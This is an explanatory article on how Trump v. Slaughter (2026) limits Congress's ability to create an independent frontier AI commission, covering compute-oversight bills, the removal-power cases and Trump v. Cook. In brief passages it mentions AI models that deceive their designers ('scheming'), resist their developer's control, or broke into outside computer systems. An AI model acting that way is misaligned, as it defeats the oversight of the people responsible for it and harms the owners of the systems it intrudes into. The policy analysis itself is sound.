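# Can the United States still create an independent frontier AI commission?

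## What is a frontier AI commission, and how was it meant to be independent?

A frontier AI commission is a proposed federal body with several members that would regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States and the computing power companies use to build them. Congress has never created one. The idea has circulated in Washington since 2023, most often as an independent agency, whose leaders the President appoints but may not dismiss over policy disagreements.

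That form is now in doubt because on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the protection against dismissal that members of the Federal Trade Commission had held. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, counts the independent commission among the most popular proposals for governing AI, and he concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026) that the ruling eliminated that option. How much the ruling removed depends on what work such a commission would do and how much of its design relied on that protection.

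### The tools of compute oversight

"Compute" means the chips, data centres and processing time that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute oversight is public control over compute at large scale. It is appealing because chips are physical objects that officials can count, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Lawmakers usually measure a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) by its number of arithmetic operations, and two of the Senate bills described below set their threshold at 10²⁶.

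Reporting duties are the most basic tool. Developers tell the regulator about training runs above a set size, and owners of large data centres tell it what they own and where. These duties can be simple. Senators Mitt Romney and Jack Reed and three colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* that December. The bill would require the owner of any data centre whose machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second to report a location and a name. A data centre of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

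A chip registry would record the owner and location of each advanced chip and update the record at every resale, so that officials could spot large clusters that nobody had reported. Under a licensing system, a developer needs the regulator's approval before starting a training run above a certain size, or before releasing the resulting model. In an inspection, officials enter a data centre or examine a company's logs to check the company's reports.

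Customer checks require firms that sell chips or rent out processing time over the internet (cloud providers) to find out who their customers are, much as banks do. Under the Romney-Reed bill, a provider would record the customer's name, internet address, place of use and ultimate owners, and would report transactions that might endanger national security. These checks would apply only to foreign customers, so they would miss a reckless domestic developer. Finally, penalties, chiefly daily fines and, in some bills, prison, give companies a reason to comply with the other duties.

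### The parts of an independent agency

American independent agencies tend to share several features. Their members decide by vote and serve fixed terms, which end in different years so that a new President does not fill every seat at once. A partisan-balance requirement limits any one party to a bare majority of the seats. The Senate confirms each member. For-cause removal protection allows the President to dismiss a member only for reasons listed in the statute, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Officials without this protection are subject to at-will removal, which means the President can dismiss them for any reason or none.

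Lawyers and legislators treated removal protection as the feature the others depended on. Without it, a President could end a commissioner's five-year term in the second year. Staggered terms would not keep earlier Presidents' appointees in office, because the President could remove them too. Senate confirmation would not prevent these removals, since it applies only to appointments.

A limit on seats per party cannot guarantee partisan balance if the President can remove commissioners at will. Suppose a commission has five seats, a limit of three per party, and a quorum (the number of members who must be present to act) of three. The President could dismiss the two members from the other party, nominate nobody to replace them, and govern through the remaining three without breaking the party limit. Even without dismissals, a commissioner who knows she could lose her job over a vote on a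 licence has a reason to vote as the President wants.

Even a fully protected commission was subject to political influence. Presidents chose the members and commonly the chair, and Congress set the budget. Wilf-Townsend concedes that electoral accountability requires elected officials to have some oversight of agencies, and that this oversight brings political influence. The protection let Congress decide how much of that influence to allow.

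### Two proposals from 2023

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework for an AI law that began with an "independent oversight body". According to the text from Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with the body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, would keep a public database of models and failures, and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown, linked the licensing idea to its executive director's June 2023 testimony to the House that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

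The framework does not specify who would lead the body, how many members it would have, how long they would serve or how they could be removed. Wilf-Townsend reads it as a proposal for insulation from the President, and reports that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year. But the framework's only concrete safeguard is a set of strong conflict-of-interest rules for staff, meant to address "capture and revolving door concerns", which are about industry influence. "Independent" may therefore have meant independent of the companies at least as much as independent of the White House.

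In May 2023, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a far more detailed proposal, the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, which updated an earlier Bennet bill. Axios (2023) reported that the new version listed generative AI, which produces text or images, among the technologies behind the harms it was meant to address. Under the bill, the President would appoint five members to a Federal Digital Platform Commission for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. No more than three could belong to the same party, three would make a quorum, and the remaining members could act despite vacancies. The President would also choose the chair, who would serve as the commission's chief executive.

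The design has two gaps. The bill does not stagger the commissioners' terms, although it does stagger those of an 18-member Code Council that would draft technical standards, and it has no clause on removing commissioners. In 2023 the missing clause mattered less than it seems to now, because the Supreme Court had previously inferred protection from removal when a statute did not mention it, for a war-claims commission in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). But under the strict definition, which requires that protection to be in the statute itself, the best-developed commission bill of the period did not create an independent agency. It did protect the commission from the White House in one unusual way, by letting it collect information from companies whatever the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget and regulatory office, decided about the request under the federal paperwork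 law.

The commission could write binding rules, require audits of algorithms, demand data, order a company to stop a practice and impose civil penalties of up to 15 per cent of a company's yearly global revenue. Bennet's bill defines a digital platform as an online intermediary, including services whose content is mostly generated by algorithms, so a public chatbot would probably fall under it. The definition would not cover chips, data centres or training runs, so a company training even the world's largest model would have no obligations to the commission until it made the model available to users.

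### Proposals that place the work inside a department

Tools aimed at compute appear in bills that would not create an independent regulator. The Romney-Reed bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a new Under Secretary with national security experience, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. The bill sets no term and no limit on removal, so the President could remove the Under Secretary at will. A developer could also appeal a prohibition to the Secretary of Commerce, another political appointee, who could change it "as the Secretary considers appropriate".

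The Under Secretary would have considerable powers within that chain of command. Besides the data-centre reports and customer checks, any developer wanting to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would first have to test it using an evaluation designed by the Under Secretary and submit the results. The Under Secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the release if the model posed national security risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would carry up to ten years in prison, and breaches of the act would bring fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Bennet's ceiling would be $3 billion for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

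The bill covers a narrow range of risks, however. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Hassan's office described it as dealing only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and the bill's text forbids the Under Secretary to require tests for anything else. A model that resisted its developer's control would fall outside the review unless that behaviour also raised one of the listed threats. The bill authorises $50 million for the office, whereas Bennet's commission would have started at $100 million and grown to $500 million a year.

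Hawley and Blumenthal also dropped the independent body they had proposed in their 2023 framework. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would instead create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, under a cabinet secretary whom the President can dismiss at will. Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour). Those who refused could not deploy their systems and would pay at least $1 million a day.

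This requirement is weaker than a licence because a developer whose system did badly in the tests could still release it, provided the company had taken part and supplied what the Secretary requested. But the programme would look at a wider set of dangers than the Romney-Reed office, including loss of human control and "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators.

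The 2025 bill also postpones the decision about which body would permanently oversee AI. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could suggest an office in an existing agency or a new agency. The plan would include recommendations on licensing and on continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. This monitoring is the closest any of these four texts comes to a chip registry. The programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

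The 2023 proposals offered some form of independence but no tools aimed at compute, while the later bills offered such tools, or a plan for them, without independence. None of the four was a complete Senate bill with both. A frontier AI commission with both would combine features from separate proposals, and *Slaughter* did not strike down any finished draft of it.

### Proposals since July 2026

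More proposals followed in the summer and autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. On September 9 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked Congress for binding national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory, "capability-based" regulation, in which duties would depend on what a model can do. This trigger differs from a count of operations, and it would require a regulator that can test models as well as count chips.

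NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* treats OpenAI's call as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation, and notes that critics close to the White House complain such rules would protect the largest developers from smaller rivals. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists the company's proposals as testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds evaluation gates before deployment. Neither article lists an independent commission among the proposals. In a blueprint from earlier in the year, OpenAI had referred to a "primary institution for frontier AI safety" in the federal government, a role that a bureau under a cabinet secretary could fill.

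Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced a House bill that proposes independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill turns one part of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislation. The draft would also require those developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, according to FedScoop. In both OpenAI's list and the House bill, "independent" now describes the people who check the companies' work rather than the regulator.

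Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a far stronger regulator in the cabinet. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in late September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence led by a secretary. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists powers to authorise the development of advanced models, inspect them before release and order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. The House version sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that in the earlier Senate bills, and the secretary would adjust it each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

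Advanced AI development would also stop until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The plan would give the widest powers in any of these proposals to a Cabinet secretary, whom the President can ordinarily fire at will. A President could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules.

None of this is close to becoming law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives Sanders's bill long odds in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder measures, and The Standard reports that a Trump executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Even so, Senator Mark Warner and two fellow Democrats have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations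 Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes as part of a wider push for federal oversight. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

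## What did the Supreme Court decide about removing commissioners?

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule a 1935 decision that let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal. The senators who proposed AI commissions in 2023 could still rely on the 1935 decision. Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no clause on how senior officials can lose their posts. Article II, the part on the presidency, vests "the executive Power" in the President and has him nominate those officials, subject to the Senate's consent.

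### From Myers to Collins, 1926 to 2021

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that President Wilson could fire a postmaster, Frank Myers, without the Senate's consent, even though an 1876 statute required it. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that no President can carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to choose the people who act for him and remove those he can no longer take responsibility for. The dispute was only about the Senate's power to block a removal, but Taft's reasoning covered executive officials in general. In 2026 the majority relied on that general reasoning, while the dissenters argued that only the ruling on the Senate's power had ever been binding.

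The Court decided *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* nine years later, in 1935. President Roosevelt wanted to replace William Humphrey, a conservative whom President Hoover had put on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Humphrey refused to resign, and Roosevelt dismissed him two years into a seven-year term. The one-line dismissal letter gave none of the reasons the statute required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for Humphrey's pay.

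The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice Sutherland described the FTC's work as mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". The agency wrote reports for Congress, advised courts on antitrust remedies, and defined what a general ban on unfair competition covered. On that description, it held no executive power, so *Myers* did not apply. Within weeks, the House added the same kind of protection from removal to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions.

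In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court applied the 1935 ruling to the War Claims Commission, which decided compensation claims from prisoners of war and interned civilians. President Eisenhower had removed a member whom President Truman had appointed. The statute had no provision on removing commissioners, but the Court inferred that they were protected from removal at will because their job was to judge individual claims.

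*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated crimes by high officials. The Attorney General could remove the counsel only for good cause. The Court upheld this protection by seven votes to one, even though prosecution is hard to classify as anything but executive work. Chief Justice Rehnquist set aside the "quasi" categories and asked whether the restriction kept the President from doing his constitutional job. He conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers, even those it had in 1935, would now count as executive to some degree. *Morrison* therefore extended removal protection while giving up the original reason for it, and both sides in *Slaughter* claimed the case as support.

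From 2010 the Court stopped extending protection against removal without cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), it considered a board that regulates auditors, whose members could be removed only by the Securities and Exchange Commission and only for cause. The Justices assumed that the President could, in turn, remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down the board members' protection and left the commissioners' protection in place.

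In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the President dismiss the bureau's single director only for cause. The Court treated the President's removal power as the general rule, with exceptions for some inferior officers and for expert commissions with several members. In a part of his opinion that two other Justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by making the bureau a multi-member agency. Anyone designing an AI regulator in 2023 had good reason to read that as advice to choose a commission.

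In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged the structure of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which, like the consumer bureau, had a single director protected from removal. The agency's defenders pointed out that it regulated far fewer businesses than the bureau. The Court said that the outcome does not depend on how broad an agency's authority is, and struck down the protection. Giving an AI regulator a narrow remit would therefore do little to help it survive a similar challenge.

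### The firings and emergency orders of 2025

After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed dozens of officials from commissions with removal protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of at least eight agencies sued. Two of the first were Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants. Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025) reports that the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reinstated both on April 7 by a 7–4 vote.

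The Supreme Court suspended the reinstatements that May, while the appeals continued. California Insider's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Trump’s Firing of Labor Board Members* quotes the order's two reasons. The government was likely to show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power", and letting a removed official keep using that power would harm the government more than being kept out would harm a wrongly removed official. The stay did not settle who was right, but it showed how the Justices were leaning. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that the Court should not use its emergency docket to revise existing law.

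Lower courts then had to decide how much of the 1935 ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*, still applied. HRD's *D.C. Circuit rules presidents may remove NLRB, MSPB leaders at will* (2025) reports that on December 5, 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel reversed the rulings for Wilcox and Harris and held the limits on removing members of both boards unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* explains that Judges Gregory Katsas and Justin Walker thought *Seila Law* had already reinterpreted *Humphrey's Executor*, so they did not need the Supreme Court to overrule it.

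Rebecca Slaughter's case was harder to distinguish from Humphrey's, because she sat on the same commission under the same removal clause. In March 2025 Trump fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. He alleged no inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and in September the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that order because the Supreme Court had decided the same question in 1935. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case before the D.C. Circuit had decided the appeal. It heard argument on December 8, 2025, and ruled on June 29, 2026.

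### The majority's argument

Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett, although Thomas did not join a short passage on what the ruling leaves open. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution vests the whole executive power in one President.
2. Officials who carry out the laws are therefore using his power, and must answer to him for how they use it.
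3. They answer to him only if he can remove them at will, since otherwise they could use his power against his wishes.
4. FTC commissioners carry out the laws, so the President may remove them at will and the statute that forbids it is invalid.

Roberts drew on the Constitutional Convention of 1787 to support the claim about a single President. Most states at the time had weak governors who could act only with the consent of a council. Some delegates wanted a plural executive for the national government too, and called a single one the seed of monarchy, but they lost. Alexander Hamilton defended the result in *The Federalist*, a series of essays for ratification, by arguing that a plural executive hides faults because the public cannot tell whom to blame. Roberts concluded that officials below the President are his assistants, and that it is unfair to blame a President for an assistant he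 cannot dismiss.

The Supreme Court listed three kinds of power that make the FTC executive. The commission writes rules with the force of law, such as those on when websites must get parental consent before collecting children's data. It investigates companies, judges cases against them in-house, and can issue orders that they must obey or face fines, before any court has reviewed those orders. It also sues in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. Roberts also gave a general test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power".

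Roberts read *Humphrey's Executor* as narrowly as its words allow, so that it covers only an agency with no executive power at all, and then added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." The doctrine of stare decisis ordinarily requires the Court to follow its earlier decisions, so he had to justify departing from this one. He found that all four factors the Court weighs in such cases counted against the precedent.

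Roberts argued that the ruling was poorly reasoned because it relabelled investigation and prosecution as something other than executive work. He quoted the administrative law scholar Peter Strauss, who wrote in 1984 that only "blind feats of definition" made this possible. Roberts also found the ruling inconsistent with later cases, which had treated lawsuits and rule-making as executive, and unworkable, since judges and Slaughter's own lawyers had between them proposed five different readings of which agencies it protected. Congress had relied on the ruling to build agencies, but in Roberts's view it had done so to gain power at the President's expense, and a branch of government cannot acquire a power by exercising it for long enough. He cited Justice Kagan, one of the dissenters, who had written as a law professor in 2001 that insulating an agency from the President tends to strengthen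 Congress's authority over it.

### The dispute over the text

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, accepted that there is one President but denied that this implies anything about removal. Hamilton, the best-known defender of a single executive, did not think that having one meant the President could remove officials alone. He wrote in *The Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" them.

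Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace", a reading scholars still debate. He added that by 1793 Hamilton had described removal as part of the President's power. Sotomayor replied that James Kent and Joseph Story, two leading early commentators on the Constitution, both understood the passage to be about removal.

She also argued that the majority could not settle the case by quoting the vesting clause, because the parties disagreed about whether "the executive Power" includes an unlimited power to dismiss. In eighteenth-century England, Parliament often restricted the Crown's power to remove even high officers, and some American states with similar vesting clauses limited their governors in the same way. Under Article I, Congress also creates the federal offices themselves.

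Sotomayor read the President's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" as an obligation, not a source of power. On her reading, a President who dismisses an official in breach of a statute is failing to execute a law. Roberts's best textual reply was that in the governments the framers knew, whoever appointed an official could normally remove him, and the framers would probably have said so in the Constitution if they meant to depart from that convention. But the convention fits a President who appoints alone better than one who needs the Senate's consent, as Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 77.

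### The debate of 1789

Both opinions discuss at length the summer of 1789, when the First Congress set up the first departments. A draft bill said that the Secretary of Foreign Affairs would "be removable by the President". James Madison's allies had the words taken out because they feared the phrase would imply that Congress had granted the President the power of removal. The final version mentioned removal only to say what should happen to the department's papers "whenever" the President removed the Secretary.

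For Roberts, this "Decision of 1789" settled the matter. If the President's removal power comes from the Constitution and not from a statute, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit his pardon power. Roberts cited Madison's statement that the legislature "has no right to diminish or modify" the executive power, and Chief Justice Marshall's later description of the removal power as fixed in the Constitution.

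Sotomayor replied that the House was instead debating whether the President needed the Senate's agreement to remove an official. No version of the bill dealt with limits on his reasons for removal. She added that an unlimited removal power lacks the explicit clause and long English history that support the pardon power.

The historical record better supports the dissent on this point. Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor whose 2023 article with Aditya Bamzai the majority cites, wrote in 2006 that the decision "did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify" the President's power. The passage Roberts quotes from the 2023 article is consistent with this, because it says that the first statutes implied a constitutional power of removal but leaves open whether Congress may regulate that power. Roberts also needed to show that Congress cannot regulate a power that comes from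 the Constitution, and for that he relied on Madison's speech and later writers, not on anything the House voted on.

Those later writers also don't clearly support either opinion. Story wrote in 1833 that the vote of 1789 seemed to express the view that Congress could not limit the removal power, but on the previous page he had treated the question as open. Madison suggested that the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties were partly judicial, should not serve at the President's pleasure. According to the majority, he actually proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President", which would have left the President free to remove the Comptroller.

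In 1790 Congress put a five-member Sinking Fund Commission in charge of managing the national debt. Two members were the Vice President and the Chief Justice, whom the President could not dismiss from those offices. The majority said he could still have removed them from the commission. Sotomayor answered that nobody has shown that a President ever did so.

### Practice, precedent and accountability

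Sotomayor's other main argument was based on what Congress and Presidents had done since 1887. That year they created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways, and the President could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. A customs board followed in 1890, the Federal Reserve in 1913 and the FTC in 1914. By 2026 dozens of agencies had the same limit on removal, and more than a dozen Presidents had accepted it. The Court had given such practice great weight in earlier disputes between the branches, even when it began long after the founding.

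The majority answered with *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Court struck down the legislative veto, a device that let Congress cancel executive actions without passing a law. The Court did so even though Congress had written nearly 300 of those vetoes into statutes over fifty years. Sotomayor pointed out that the legislative veto violated explicit constitutional rules on how a bill becomes law, whereas no explicit rule forbids removal protection. That difference is real, but its importance depends on whether one already accepts the majority's reading of Article II.

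The dissenters' argument from precedent was weaker. They called the case "profoundly easy" because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same clause. But Sutherland's opinion in that case rested on the claim that the FTC had no executive power, which neither Slaughter nor the dissenters defended. They relied instead on *Morrison*, where the Court had kept the result of *Humphrey's* but changed the reasoning. Slaughter proposed that courts ask whether Congress's limits on removal were reasonable. Roberts objected that such a loose test would let Congress take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and much of the Justice Department.

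The dissenters disputed the claim that the FTC had outgrown the 1935 ruling, noting that the commission could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935. If later powers such as civil penalties went too far, they argued, the Court could have struck down those powers and left the commissioners protected from removal. The majority did not take up that remedy. It also did not consider the FTC's growth decisive, because it said the commission had exercised executive power even in 1935.

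The justices' dispute over history reflects a disagreement about what accountability is for. Roberts held that voters can judge a government only when one person is responsible for it. Sotomayor answered that the Constitution also values continuity and impartial administration, and that Presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC. They named its chair, shaped its budget and could remove commissioners for neglecting their duties, and the commission's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. Removal at will also lets the President punish commissioners for decisions the President dislikes, which Sotomayor feared and the majority considered the purpose of the power.

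Sotomayor also complained that the majority gave no principle for its exceptions. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, and Roberts left open the status of the Tax Court and similar bodies. Sotomayor asked why a protected official would make the President's job impossible at the FTC but not at the Federal Reserve, which can also seek fines from private parties.

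Scholarship supports both sides of the case. Andrea Katz and Noah Rosenblum, whom Sotomayor quotes, wrote in 2023 that most contemporary scholars regard Taft's account of 1789 in *Myers* as "tendentious and historically inaccurate". Jane Manners and Lev Menand argued in 2021 that the founding generation understood a fixed term of office to rule out earlier removal, which would mean that some of the first federal commissioners were protected without any special clause. Bamzai and Prakash's work on the President's constitutional power to remove supports the majority, as does Akhil Amar's 1996 claim that the Convention had rejected a "committee-style" executive branch. On balance, the recent historical work that the two opinions cite favours the dissent. Criticism of the legal reasoning in *Humphrey's Executor* has wider support, including from scholars and judges with no particular attachment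 to presidential power.

### What the ruling settled, and what others infer from it

The Supreme Court decided only that the removal clause for FTC commissioners is unconstitutional. Roberts wrote that the ruling does not "determine the fate of officials not before us". The statutes for other commissions still contain removal clauses, which the Court has not struck down.

There is still a strong case that the ruling extends to other commissions. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress "likely" can no longer protect members of any commission that wields executive power from removal, and that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of agencies at will. The National Law Review's *What the Supreme Court’s Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* (2026) reaches the same view about the labour board, whose removal clause resembles the FTC's. Both are predictions,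 but they rest on the majority's reasoning, which does not depend on anything peculiar to the FTC because it starts from premises about the presidency and tests what an agency does to private parties.

The same reasoning applies to a commission that Congress has not yet created. It also takes away any help that *Wiener* might have given Senator Bennet's proposed platform commission, whose bill has no removal clause. A court has little reason to infer protection from removal that Congress could not have enacted explicitly, unless the commission only judged claims.

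### How judges have applied it since

Litigation over the earlier firings has so far favored the President. By July 8, 2026, a federal judge in Washington, Tanya Chutkan, had ordered Jocelyn Samuels, a former vice chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to explain why the ruling did not require dismissal of her lawsuit, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Supreme Court Decision May Cement Presidential Control Over the NLRB* (2026). The order required the fired official to show that her agency was different.

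Wilcox's case ended when the Supreme Court declined to review the D.C. Circuit's December 2025 decision against her. That refusal was not a ruling on the merits, although The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* presents it as the Justices approving her dismissal. The decision remains in force in the D.C. Circuit, so the NLRB's members have lost their protection there, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on their statute.

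The June ruling's furthest application yet came on October 31, when Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed a suit by Alvin Brown, whom Trump had removed from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 2025. She relied on the ruling, according to Hoff (2026) in *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*. The fullest account is *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from RedState, a conservative site that welcomed the outcome. Friedrich accepted that Trump had broken the statute, which allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but held that the statute could not bind him. She also rejected Brown's claim that Trump had fired him because he is Black, finding that statistics on the dismissal of Black officials did not account for other explanations such as party and policy views.

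The NTSB is much less powerful than the FTC. It is best known for finding out why aircraft crash and recommending improvements, and people who want a similar body for AI accidents have often cited it as a model. According to RedState, Friedrich nonetheless counted its accident investigations among its executive functions, along with coordinating disaster responses, assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. Because she relied on the whole list, her decision does not establish that investigations alone would have been enough to make the agency executive.

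## Could any compute regulator still be shielded from removal?

If Congress created a five-member compute commission with staggered five-year terms and copied the removal clause that the Supreme Court struck down for the FTC, whether the clause survived would depend on what the commission did. In *Slaughter*, Roberts left room for removal protection only at an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power".

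### The commission's powers, one by one

Roberts classed three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing rules, enforcing them in-house and suing. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). That case concerned the Federal Election Commission, which polices campaign finance. Congressional leaders had chosen four of its six voting members, although the Constitution does not let Congress appoint federal officers. The Justices held that a commission chosen this way could gather information, much as a committee of Congress does, but could not make binding rules or sue.

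*Buckley* was about appointments. Roberts applied its distinction to removal without defining the exact boundary, because he thought the FTC was clearly on the executive side. The table applies his reasoning to seven jobs that Congress might give a compute commission. No court has ruled on such a body, so the entries are predictions.

| Power | Executive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a reporting threshold by rule | Yes | The rule would impose a legal duty on developers. Roberts counted as executive the FTC's power to decide which documents merging companies must supply. |
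| Granting or refusing a training licence | Almost certainly | A refusal would bind a company before any court had reviewed it, as the FTC's in-house orders can. |
| Inspecting a data centre | Probably | Roberts treated checks on whether businesses comply with the law as part of enforcing it. |
| Fining a company in-house | Yes | The FTC's power to judge companies itself, backed by financial penalties, was one of the three executive powers. |
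| Suing in court | Yes | Both *Buckley* and *Slaughter* class the choice of whether to sue as executive. |
| Testing models and publishing results | Unsettled | Publication alone informs people. If a failed test blocked a model's release, the testing would become part of enforcement. |
| Advising Congress | No | Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions. |

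The licence entry is not a plain yes only because the FTC issues no licences, so Roberts had no reason to discuss them. A licence refusal easily meets Roberts's general test, which is whether an agency carries out a statute against private parties. Sotomayor expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to be among the agencies that would lose their independence.

Inspection is harder to classify because an investigation can either help Congress legislate or enforce the law. Roberts quoted *Buckley* on "investigative" powers that merely help Congress, yet elsewhere in the opinion he called investigative powers quintessentially executive. The two passages are consistent if the classification depends on the investigation's purpose. A committee might visit data centres to learn whether the country needs a new law, while an inspector who visits one to check a company's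 report on its training runs is enforcing an existing law. Compute oversight mostly needs the second kind of visit.

Congress could write the threshold into the statute, as the Senate bills did with 10²⁶ operations, instead of letting the commission set it. The commission would then only receive the reports. This would remove one executive power, but only a new act could change the threshold, and somebody would still have to pursue developers who failed to report.

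Adding harmless duties would not help either. Roberts wrote that the Court had long ago given up the idea that a power can be only partly executive. A commission that spent nine-tenths of its time on research and issued one licence a year would still fail the test. If the commission had all seven jobs, the President could almost certainly remove its members at will.

### Why Federal Reserve governors keep their protection

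In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court Justices upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, even though they would seem to fail the same test because the Fed regulates banks and can fine them.

The dispute began in August 2025, when William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, publicly accused Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed two homes as her main residence at the same time to get better loan terms. President Trump wrote on social media that she must resign, and five days after the accusation he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause. No President had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while her lawsuit proceeded, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

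Roberts, joined by Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson, refused. The statute gives governors 14-year terms and allows the President to remove them "for cause", without listing causes. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would be enough. Cook argued that only poor performance in office, or ineligibility for it, would count. Roberts rejected both readings and required a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for the post or merely gives the President an excuse to appoint someone more to his liking.

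Roberts decided the case on the procedure, though. Under rulings from 1901 and 1903, an officer who has a fixed term and can be removed only for cause must first receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The President owed Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, but not a trial or even a meeting. The whole exchange could be in writing. A social media post that linked to an article about the accusation was not enough. The President may try again with proper notice, and the Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would justify dismissal.

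An AI commissioner could not claim this implied right to a hearing without valid removal protection, so the right would be lost if a court struck down the compute commission's removal clause. Roberts explained in a footnote that a term of years counts as fixed only if it comes with some limit on removal. Otherwise the end date is just the latest day the officer can leave.

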